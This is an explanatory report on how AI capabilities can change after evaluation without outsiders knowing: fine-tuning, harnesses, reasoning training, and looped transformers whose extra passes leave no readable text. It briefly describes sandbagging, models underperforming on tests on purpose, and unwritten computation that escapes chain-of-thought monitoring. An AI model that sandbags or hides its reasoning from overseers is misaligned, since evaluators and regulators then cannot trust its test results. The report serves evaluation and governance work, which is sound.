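# Hidden capability changes in AI models: how they arise, how they can be detected, and why they are hard to disclose

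## What is a hidden capability change?

A hidden capability change is a change to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or to how someone runs it, that makes the model more capable than the people relying on its evaluations know. Evaluations are tests that developers, outside assessors and governments use to measure what a model can do. They describe the model as it was on the day of the test, with the settings and tools the testers gave it. Developers keep working on their models afterwards. Much of this work adds little, or the developer announces it, but some of it could make a model markedly better at, say, finding flaws in software while everyone outside the company, and possibly everyone inside it, still trusts the old results.

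A capability change is hidden from anyone who does not know about it. If the developer has measured an improvement but the regulator has not heard of it, the change is hidden only from the regulator, and only until the regulator learns the result. A company can hide an improvement on purpose, or unintentionally by failing to check for it.

### How a model is built and run

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token from the text so far, adds it to the text and repeats. To make each prediction, it passes long lists of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them a little. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the leading models probably have around 100 layers. How a layer transforms the numbers depends on the model's weights,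 which are themselves numbers that the model learns in training. Large models have billions or trillions of weights.

Training happens in stages, starting with pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text and other material. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Pre-training a leading system is hard to do unnoticed because of its scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

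Post-training comes afterwards and needs less compute. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Writing down intermediate results lets the model use them in later passes through its layers, so it can solve a hard problem over several passes instead of one.

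A finished model still needs software, called a harness or scaffolding, to manage its prompts, tools and memory. The same weights can perform very differently in a good harness and a poor one. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or light training. A tester who puts little effort into elicitation may see performance well below what the model can achieve.

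AI capability used to come mostly from pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from making models larger. Hidden capability changes matter more as a result, because more of the progress now comes from work that outsiders have a harder time seeing.

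### The sixty-layer model

Suppose a developer has evaluated and deployed a model with 60 layers. The model is a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers more than once before producing the next token. This model makes two passes for each token. The evaluators tested it with two passes, and the company chose its safeguards based on their results.

Some months later, the company's engineers do a short fine-tuning run, after which four passes give better answers than two. They change the setting to four, so each token now gets 240 layers' worth of processing instead of 120. The company has done no new large training run, the model has the same number of weights, and the company may well keep selling it under the same name.

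The company is invented, but the technique is real. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes looped transformers as models that repeat part of their computation several times between one token and the next. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) explains that extra passes make the computation deeper without adding weights. In one of the two designs it studies, whoever runs the model can choose the number of passes. Looped transformers also drew attention outside the research literature because of rumours in September 2026 about the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Raschka (2026) discussed these rumours in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

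The example needs a fine-tuning run, even though the number of passes is only a setting, because more passes do not reliably help. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) cites experiments in which extra passes at run time improved reasoning, and others in which performance collapsed when networks ran for too many iterations, known as "overthinking". The fictional engineers therefore train the model so that the third and fourth passes help. The example assumes that a short run would be enough to do this in a large commercial model. The main experiments in *Beyond the Training Horizon* used toy models with three shared blocks of layers.

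### Three ways of being hidden

The developer itself may know that it changed a model without knowing what the change did. In the fictional case, the engineers could have fine-tuned the model to improve its mathematics, tested its mathematics, and never checked whether it had also become better at writing malicious code.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave this worry an early name, the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with contributors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They argue that dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone predicting or detecting them, either during development or after release. They give several reasons. A model's overall error tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can improve quite suddenly, though they acknowledge that other researchers dispute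 this. A general-purpose model might be good at far too many tasks for anyone to test them all. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a model once they have it.

That last reason is the closest to the subject here. Customers fine-tune a model on their own data, connect it to a calculator or a search engine, or sometimes just find a better way to prompt it. For example, users found that telling a model to reason step by step could improve its answers significantly without changing its weights. Anderljung and colleagues list five such techniques with an example of each, but their table has no common measure of how much each one adds. The table supports the claim that models can improve after testing, but doesn't show that the improvements are large enough to make an old safety assessment worthless.

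A duty to disclose achieves little when the developer doesn't know about the capability change. The remedy is to test for more capabilities, test again after each significant change to the model, and watch what people manage to do with it in practice.

In other cases, the developer knows about the capability and outsiders do not. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, gives examples from the time. OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on problems from the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but did not plan to release it for months. Google's engineers had a coding assistant, trained on the company's proprietary data, that nobody outside could use. The commentary supports holding models back for safety testing but raises more concern about the commercial motive, because a company whose model speeds up its own research has a strong incentive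 to keep that model from competitors.

Those examples concern whole models that the public never saw. A quiet change to a model already on sale is a narrower case, but in one respect it is worse, because customers and regulators have published test results and no obvious reason to doubt them. More testing by the developer would not help, because the developer already knows about the change. Outsiders need either a right to be told or enough access to check for themselves, and employees who speak up need protection. AI Frontiers wanted the United States government to require more transparency about companies' most capable internal systems while still guarding those systems against rivals and hackers. Those two aims are in tension. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise accepts that companies sometimes have legitimate reasons for keeping development details private, such as protecting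 trade secrets.

A capability can also be hidden in the sense that it appears only after a setting is changed or the model gets a little extra training, even if some people know it is there. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an experiment with image generators in which researchers used photographs of faces labeled for attributes such as gender and smiling. Plain prompts asking for a smiling woman gave poor results, but when the researchers intervened on the model's internal representations, it produced smiling women. They suggested that generative models in general may have abilities that simple prompting does not bring out. The experiment shows that a failed prompt does not prove a missing ability, but it is thin evidence about language models and doesn't establish how much unused ability a modern chatbot might have.

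To account for capability in reserve, an evaluator has to test what the model could become with modest effort, and then leave room for error. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed a safety margin to do this. Its example protocol allows for enhancements that the developer might make before the next round of tests, and for those that malicious or reckless outsiders might make, particularly if they have stolen the weights. A company's promise to leave its own model at two passes does not bind someone who has stolen a copy, so the remedy includes keeping the weights secure as well as controlling who can alter the settings.

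These categories overlap, and a single change can move between them. Until someone tries four passes on the sixty-layer model, the capability is in reserve and nobody knows about it. Once an engineer tries it, the developer knows. If the company then switches its customers to four passes without saying so, the regulator is relying on tests of a configuration that is no longer in use. More testing was the right advice at the start, but it doesn't solve this later problem.

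A model is sandbagging if it performs below its abilities in a test. Researchers have observed this in experiments, and it can produce the same misleadingly low score as a hidden capability change. But a model can sandbag without anyone having changed it, so sandbagging is not by itself a hidden capability change, and retesting after each update would not necessarily expose it.

### What rests on the evaluations

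Companies and governments base decisions about releasing a model partly on evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks that year, which set out how each company plans to manage risk as its models become more capable. These frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, under which the company will apply stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of capability.

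When a hidden capability change takes a model past the threshold at which a company promised to act, no test records it, so the company does not act. The company hasn't broken its promise in any obvious sense. Its filters still run and its access rules still apply, but it chose them for a weaker model.

Risk management remains largely voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law. Some governance schemes use training compute to decide which models need attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers can now improve a model by using more compute when it runs, which may make such thresholds less effective. A training-compute threshold is poorly suited to the sixty-layer model. The fine-tuning run adds very little to the training total, and the two extra passes add nothing because they happen when customers use the model.

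A model with untested abilities will not necessarily do harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates ability from propensity: a demonstration that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. The paper also distinguishes the capabilities and behaviours that matter in a given setting from those that evaluation has adequately characterised. A hidden capability change adds to the first group but not to the second. A gap between the two can also open without any gain in capability, for instance when nobody has tested a safeguard with the permissions and components that the deployed system uses, and better reporting of capability changes would not fix this.

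Tests can also overstate what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the poor match between test performance and real-world performance, and much of its evidence concerns models that do better in tests than in real use. Some models were exposed to the test questions during training, and others use shortcuts in multiple-choice formats. An evaluator could easily overrate a model's usefulness in an office and underrate its skill at breaking into computers, so a test score is not always a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

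For a model already in use, Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards whenever they learn significant new information about its capabilities. This is sensible, but someone has to decide what counts as significant. The fictional company could sincerely say that it had only done some light fine-tuning and changed a setting, and that neither required new tests. Whether that would be reasonable depends on how much capability such small changes can add.

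## How much can a small change add to a trained model?

A test score alone is a poor measure of how much a change adds, because five more points might take a slightly larger model on one test and a far larger one on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) instead converts gains into training compute. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the multiple of the original training compute that a developer would have needed to raise the score by as much as the change did.

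### Compute-equivalent gain

To calculate how much a change adds, researchers measure the model's score with and without the change at the same training compute. They then estimate how much training compute the unchanged model would need to reach the higher score, and divide that estimate by the compute the developer used.

Suppose that in one family of models, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a test score. Engineers make a small change to the newest model, and its score rises from 50 to 57. Getting those 7 points from more training compute alone would take about 5 times as much (10^0.7), so the change has a compute-equivalent gain of about 5. On the same test, a change that adds 3 points has a gain of about 2, and one that adds 20 points has a gain of 100.

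The figure of 10 points per tenfold increase is an estimate from other models, and the result is very sensitive to it. If a tenfold increase brought only 5 points, the same seven-point improvement would count as a gain of 10^1.4, or about 25. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the change was very good, or that extra training does little for that test. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of about 400 for one software agent from a slope with only two data points, and called it very uncertain. Their estimate for a combination of two techniques on a mathematics test was 1,200,000, which should not be taken literally.

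The measure also depends on the task. A gain of 5 on a mathematics test doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with five times the compute, because extra compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas learning to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic. The ratio has no meaningful value when the unchanged model cannot do the task at all, such as looking something up on the web without a browser.

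The gains from several changes also can't simply be multiplied together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a set of design improvements on small language models, separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold combined gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. A regulator who combined published figures for a company's small changes in this way could easily overestimate their total effect.

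### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues took all their results from other people's papers and sorted the techniques into five kinds: giving the model tools, improving its prompts, wrapping it in scaffolding, choosing among several candidate answers, and fine-tuning it on better data. The table gives one of their examples of each kind, with running cost as a multiple of what the model cost to run before the change.

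| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting: asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| Scaffolding: an agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
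| Choosing answers: a second model picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the estimated gains were above 5 times, and some were above 20 times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, but the data-cleaning example used far more than 1%. The summary "5 to 20 times for under 1%", which people sometimes use, leaves out the gains above 20 times and the data-cleaning example.

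Many of the figures are lower bounds, found by showing that a small model with the change beats a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer, the tool-using model in the table, started from a model whose training took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, roughly 20 times as many. The gain was therefore at least about 20-fold if nothing else separated the two models. But they came from different model families, so some of the difference may have had nothing to do with tools.

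Other comparisons have similar problems. The estimate for step-by-step prompting used a very large Google model that was undertrained for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it should have. Davidson and colleagues got smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with newer models. They also acknowledged that researchers have reasons to publish the tests on which their technique looks best. They trusted the estimates more in aggregate than individually. Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias towards flattering tests, which pushes every estimate in the same direction. The survey is good evidence that small changes can matter a great deal on some tasks, but weaker evidence about the typical size of the effect.

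A technique that uses little compute can still require a lot of human work. One of the techniques that used the least compute trained a model to check each step of a mathematical solution instead of just the final answer. Fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the original training compute. Step-by-step checking raised the score by 8 points. Using 200 times more training compute had raised it by 20, so the gain from checking was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8. But people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps by hand, which would take more than 1,100 hours even at five seconds each. Work like that might show up in a company's payroll or contracts even if the extra compute went unnoticed.

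### How much outsiders could add to GPT-4

METR's proposed safety margin raises the question of how much more a competent team can get out of a model that its developer has already worked on. METR tried to measure this with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its researchers put together 195 fairly easy tasks for software agents, including repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering science questions with a browser. They did not use these tasks in their own development work, so that the agents could not have learned them there.

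With simple scaffolding and a few examples in its prompt, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded at about 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, succeeded at about 30% with the same scaffolding. METR then added better tools and prompts. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to score possible actions, and had the agent generate eight actions at each step and take the highest-scoring one. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the margins of error were 6 points either way and the improvement was not statistically significant.

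OpenAI's post-training improved performance on these tasks about as much as moving METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. METR's own work added much less. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to increase capability dramatically once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model to act as an agent. Two popular open-source agents also did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent when using the same model.

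These numbers may be too high in some respects and too low in others. METR spent only a day or two getting the raw model to perform, which probably exaggerates what OpenAI's post-training added. METR's own gains may understate what was possible, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, without direct access to the weights, and left several obvious techniques untried. The tasks also did not focus on dangerous capabilities, which a developer may have worked on less, leaving more room for easy gains. METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Its study reflects what a small outside team could do with the methods of 2023. A developer with full access and newer methods, which have since appeared, might add more.

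### Rewarding correct answers

In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with a large pre-trained model and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. For math problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one, and for programming problems, the computer ran the model's code against a set of tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but did not tell it how to reason.

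For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divided the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards varied. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct. The average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The method then adjusts the weights to make the answers with positive values more likely, but limits how much the model can change in one step.

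DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's average score on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The first version of the preprint gave 71.0% for single attempts, the figure in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) and many other accounts.

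Part of the improvement came suddenly. For the first 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek cut off answers at 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit, and both the model's score and the length of its answers jumped. A test result from just before the change would soon have been out of date, even though DeepSeek had changed only the output limit.

The whole procedure was small only in comparison with pre-training. It ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, so the model wrote more than five million answers. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, guesses that the reasoning models it examined took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. On several science and mathematics tests, it estimates the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning at roughly 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

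That estimate rests on guesses about which models share a common base. For example, Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The gains were also uneven, with essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection and hardly any on guessing where a photograph was taken. Still, a gain of around 10 from a modest amount of extra training is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of METR's result. GPT-4-era techniques may have been nearing their limits, but capable models could be improved much further than those techniques allowed.

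### Did training add the ability or bring it out?

Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model to do things it could not do before or makes it reliably use methods it already had but seldom used. The difference matters to an evaluator because a sufficiently thorough test of the old model could give some warning only if that model already had the ability.

Prompting gives the clearest evidence that a model already had an ability, because it doesn't change the weights. Davidson and colleagues estimated that putting solved examples in the prompt improved performance as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute on one set of language tests, and about a twofold increase on others. Fine-tuning on small sets of examples gives similar but weaker evidence. OpenAI used about 6,200 human demonstrations to teach GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser, using about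 0.01% of the compute for its original training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain was equivalent to about a 13-fold increase in training compute. A few thousand demonstrations can't contain much general knowledge, so the model presumably already had most of the language skills it needed, but the browser also supplied facts that it lacked.

DeepSeek's results partly fit both views. The model solved 15.6% of the competition problems before any reinforcement learning, and the method needs some success to work. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong and equally well formatted, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. This suggests that reinforcement learning amplifies what the model can already do. But a model that improves on easier problems may begin to solve harder ones occasionally, and can then learn from those too. After thousands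 of such steps, it could be doing things that the original model would practically never have done, and "bringing out" may no longer be the right description.

Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the same model writes a longer chain of thought. About half of the gain came from training and half from longer thinking. The two parts multiply, so if the total gain is tenfold, each part is worth about threefold. Longer thinking does not change the weights, so a user can switch it on or off. The comparison does not show whether training created new abilities or made old ones more reliable.

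DeepSeek fine-tuned small models on the written reasoning of its large one. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that these models did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that examples can sometimes add an ability that a model would not develop from its own attempts, but good examples might also just be a faster way to strengthen a weak habit the model already had.

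For safety purposes, this distinction matters less than it sounds. A model that finds a working attack once in a thousand attempts has the ability in some sense, but most people could not make much use of it. Training that raises the rate to one in two greatly increases the risk, whether or not it counts as adding a new ability. This is a reason to let the model try many times during testing and to take rare successes seriously. Even if every attempt fails, that is weak evidence about what the next round of training will do.

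### One model in two harnesses

A model's performance can change substantially even when its weights stay the same. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The benchmark scores models partly on how few actions they take compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

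Those two scores come from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. The choice of harness affected the score at every setting in the table.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

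The two setups handled the model's memory differently. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and it uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue without losing track of what came before. The Provider Adapter scored better and also cost less. At maximum effort, its run cost about $17,000, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run.

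OpenAI had explained the effect two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly on the games, so OpenAI's staff examined its attempts. The benchmark's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest moves. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra, from a different set of games, support the explanation.

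The harness accounts for only part of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so Astra's 62.7% is a large improvement under nearly the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combines the effects of a new model and a new harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure to claim that the model had saturated the benchmark.

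ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, which lets people compare companies on the same terms, but a safety evaluator has a different job. OpenAI says it uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so anyone who judged the risk from the Standard score alone would have underestimated a configuration already close to what customers had. This suggests that evaluators should test the product as people will use it, and preferably also in the strongest harness a determined user could build.

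### Progress across the field, and the trouble with small trials

Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. They combine the effects of many changes, most of them in pre-training, so they can't be used to predict what a particular fine-tuning run will do. But they give a rough idea of how much improvement comes from methods instead of hardware.

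Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They modeled capability as k × log(compute) + b, where k is how fast capability rises with log(compute) when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

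The slope is as much of a problem here as it was in the example with seven points. The newest Llama family alone gives a factor of about 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Other methods give different answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate of 3.22 times a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is about how little compute later developers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Its figure of about 60 depends partly on a subjective choice of how much weight to give each level. These estimates are too far apart for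 any single annual rate to be a reliable guide to how quickly an old evaluation goes out of date.

Some of these methods stay inside the companies that find them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Methods that spread through the field improved efficiency by only 7.5 times over the period it studied. The paper still attributes most progress at the frontier to larger training runs. But its findings suggest that an outsider who knows how much compute a company used may badly misjudge how capable the resulting model is.

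Gundlach and colleagues argue that the value of an improvement can depend on the size of the model. They started from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which had found a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. When they removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time, most turned out to have increased efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Even with generous allowances for what they had not tested, the total gain at small scale was less than 100 times.

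They then compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the models got larger. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. If that trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, an LSTM would need 352 times as much. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data together account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

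The extrapolation goes far beyond the largest transformer tested, which had about 29 million weights, so a small error in the measured trend could change the result a lot. More careful tuning might also have improved the older networks' results. The direction of the effect is more believable than the figure of 352, and post-training results also support it. Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools at all.

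Developers usually test ideas on small models because large experiments are expensive. This seems safe enough for most ideas, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the other design improvements they tested gave nearly the same advantage at every size. A few ideas could look modest in a small trial but be very valuable in the developer's largest model. Gundlach and colleagues even consider methods that make small models worse and large ones better, although they don't give an example. Outside researchers would be the most likely to dismiss such a method, because they rarely have the compute for a large test. The developer can find out what the method does at scale by applying it to its largest model, but by then it has already built the more capable system.

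## How can repeating a model's layers leave capability in reserve?

Most of the changes described so far altered a model's weights or the software around it. A looped transformer can also be changed through its loop count, the number of times it repeats its layers for each token. Whether a higher count brings out reserve capability depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

### One token through an ordinary transformer

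When an ordinary 60-layer model receives a question, it represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Each layer changes these lists in two main steps. Attention brings information from earlier tokens' lists into each list, and a feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. After layer 60, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick a token, then feeds that token in at layer 1.

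Information can move up from one layer to the next. It can also move forward from earlier tokens to later ones, because attention at layer 30 can read what layer 30 received for earlier tokens. But a result from layer 60 can get back to layer 1 only through the token the model writes. An ordinary transformer can do a great deal of computation in parallel for each token, but only a limited number of steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that if a problem needs more steps than that, each depending on the one before, the model has to write some of them out.

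### The same layers again

A looped transformer feeds the lists of numbers from its top layer back into its bottom layer. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small openly available model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice. Step 23 reuses the weights of layer 1, step 24 reuses those of layer 2, and so on up to step 44, so the model gets the depth of 44 layers from the weights of 22. It writes nothing between the two passes, so the extra computation leaves no visible text.

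Repeating a calculation can help even when the rule stays the same. One way to find the square root of 2 is to start with a guess x and repeatedly replace it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, the guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, the last of which is correct to four decimal places. Each round gets closer because it starts from a better guess. A fourth round would change almost nothing, which shows how the gains from repetition can run out. A looped transformer also works on its own partial results, but repeating the rule its layers have learned is not guaranteed to improve them.

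Looping saves memory for weights but not computation. Two passes through 22 layers take about as much computation as one pass through 44 different layers. They also need as much space in the model's cache, which stores what attention needs from earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to recompute it.

Extra passes seem to help with reasoning more than with recall. Raschka describes experiments in *Beyond Parameters* (2025) in which looping hardly changed how much a model could memorise but improved its results on multi-step mathematics. If that holds for large models, more loops might help a model combine the facts it has learned, but would not give it new ones.

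Some other designs pass hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the model, directly from one token to the next. Older recurrent neural networks did this as they read a text. COCONUT, a design from researchers at Meta, does it during reasoning by feeding the model's final hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. After 1,000 such steps, the model has gone through all its layers 1,000 times in a row without producing anything readable. In the usual looped design, the sequence ends each time the model writes a token, so two passes through 60 layers give 120 layers in sequence before each token, however long the answer is.

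That limit disappears if the passes share a cache. With separate caches, the first pass over a new token can read only first-pass results from earlier tokens. With a shared cache, it may be able to read results from the last pass over the previous token and continue from there. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that the unwritten chain can then grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Engineers might share a cache simply to save memory. Nanbeige's developers tried it and got a worse model, but other researchers found almost no loss in their model's performance. A change made to save memory could therefore add far more hidden computation than an extra pass would.

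### A model trained for a variable loop count

The clearest evidence that a loop count can hold capability in reserve comes from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They trained a looped model with 3.5 billion weights on about 800 billion tokens. Of its eight layers, two run once at the start, four repeat in the middle, and two run once at the end. With r loops, the input passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, which is 132 at 32 loops. Each loop receives the original input as well as the previous loop's result, much as the square-root rule uses the number 2 in every round.

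During training, the researchers repeatedly chose the number of loops at random, with an average of 32, most draws below that and a few much higher. The model therefore had to learn to give a usable answer after a few loops and a better one after many. To reduce computation, the researchers calculated updates to the repeated layers from only the last eight loops.

The table gives the finished model's scores, in percent, on five multiple-choice tests. The weights are the same in every column.

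| Test | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 34.9 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 24.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| SciQ (science facts) | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |

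The gap was even wider on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren. The model solved none of them with one loop and between 35% and 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strict the scoring was about answer format. Anyone who had tested it only at one loop would have concluded that it could not do this kind of mathematics.

Testing with only one loop would also have hidden nearly all of the model's later improvement on ARC-Easy. Geiping and colleagues compared the finished model with a version saved after 180 billion tokens of training. Between the two versions, the score rose only from 34.0% to 34.9% at one loop, but from 53.6% to 69.9% at 32 loops.

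The gains level off, though. Going from 16 to 32 loops changed every score in the table by less than a point. A version of the model made by averaging weights from late in training scored 47.2% on GSM8K at 64 loops, up from about 45% at 32. Geiping and colleagues found that the improvement always followed an S-shaped curve, and that where it plateaued depended on the task.

The plateau also depended on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, extra loops stopped helping after about 8 to 12 when the prompt contained only the question. With one solved example, the model kept improving until about 20 loops, and with 25 to 50 examples, until about 32. An evaluator who tried higher loop counts without examples could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had no capability in reserve.

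The model was still weak by the standards of its time. It solved 28% of GSM8K problems in the standard format, while OLMo-2, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights and five times as much training text, solved 67%. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of their model without loops on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, it scored about 2% on GSM8K, compared with 9% to 10% for the looped version. But the looped version did far more calculation for each token, and training it took roughly as much compute as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights, so the comparison doesn't show that looping is a better use of compute than adding layers.

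A model can have a loop count that anyone can raise and still have no capability in reserve. An earlier attempt at the same model learned to ignore the previous loop's output, and its predictions were no better with 32 loops than with one. The loops became useful only after the researchers changed how the model rescales its numbers between layers and lowered the learning rate.

### Later models use fewer loops

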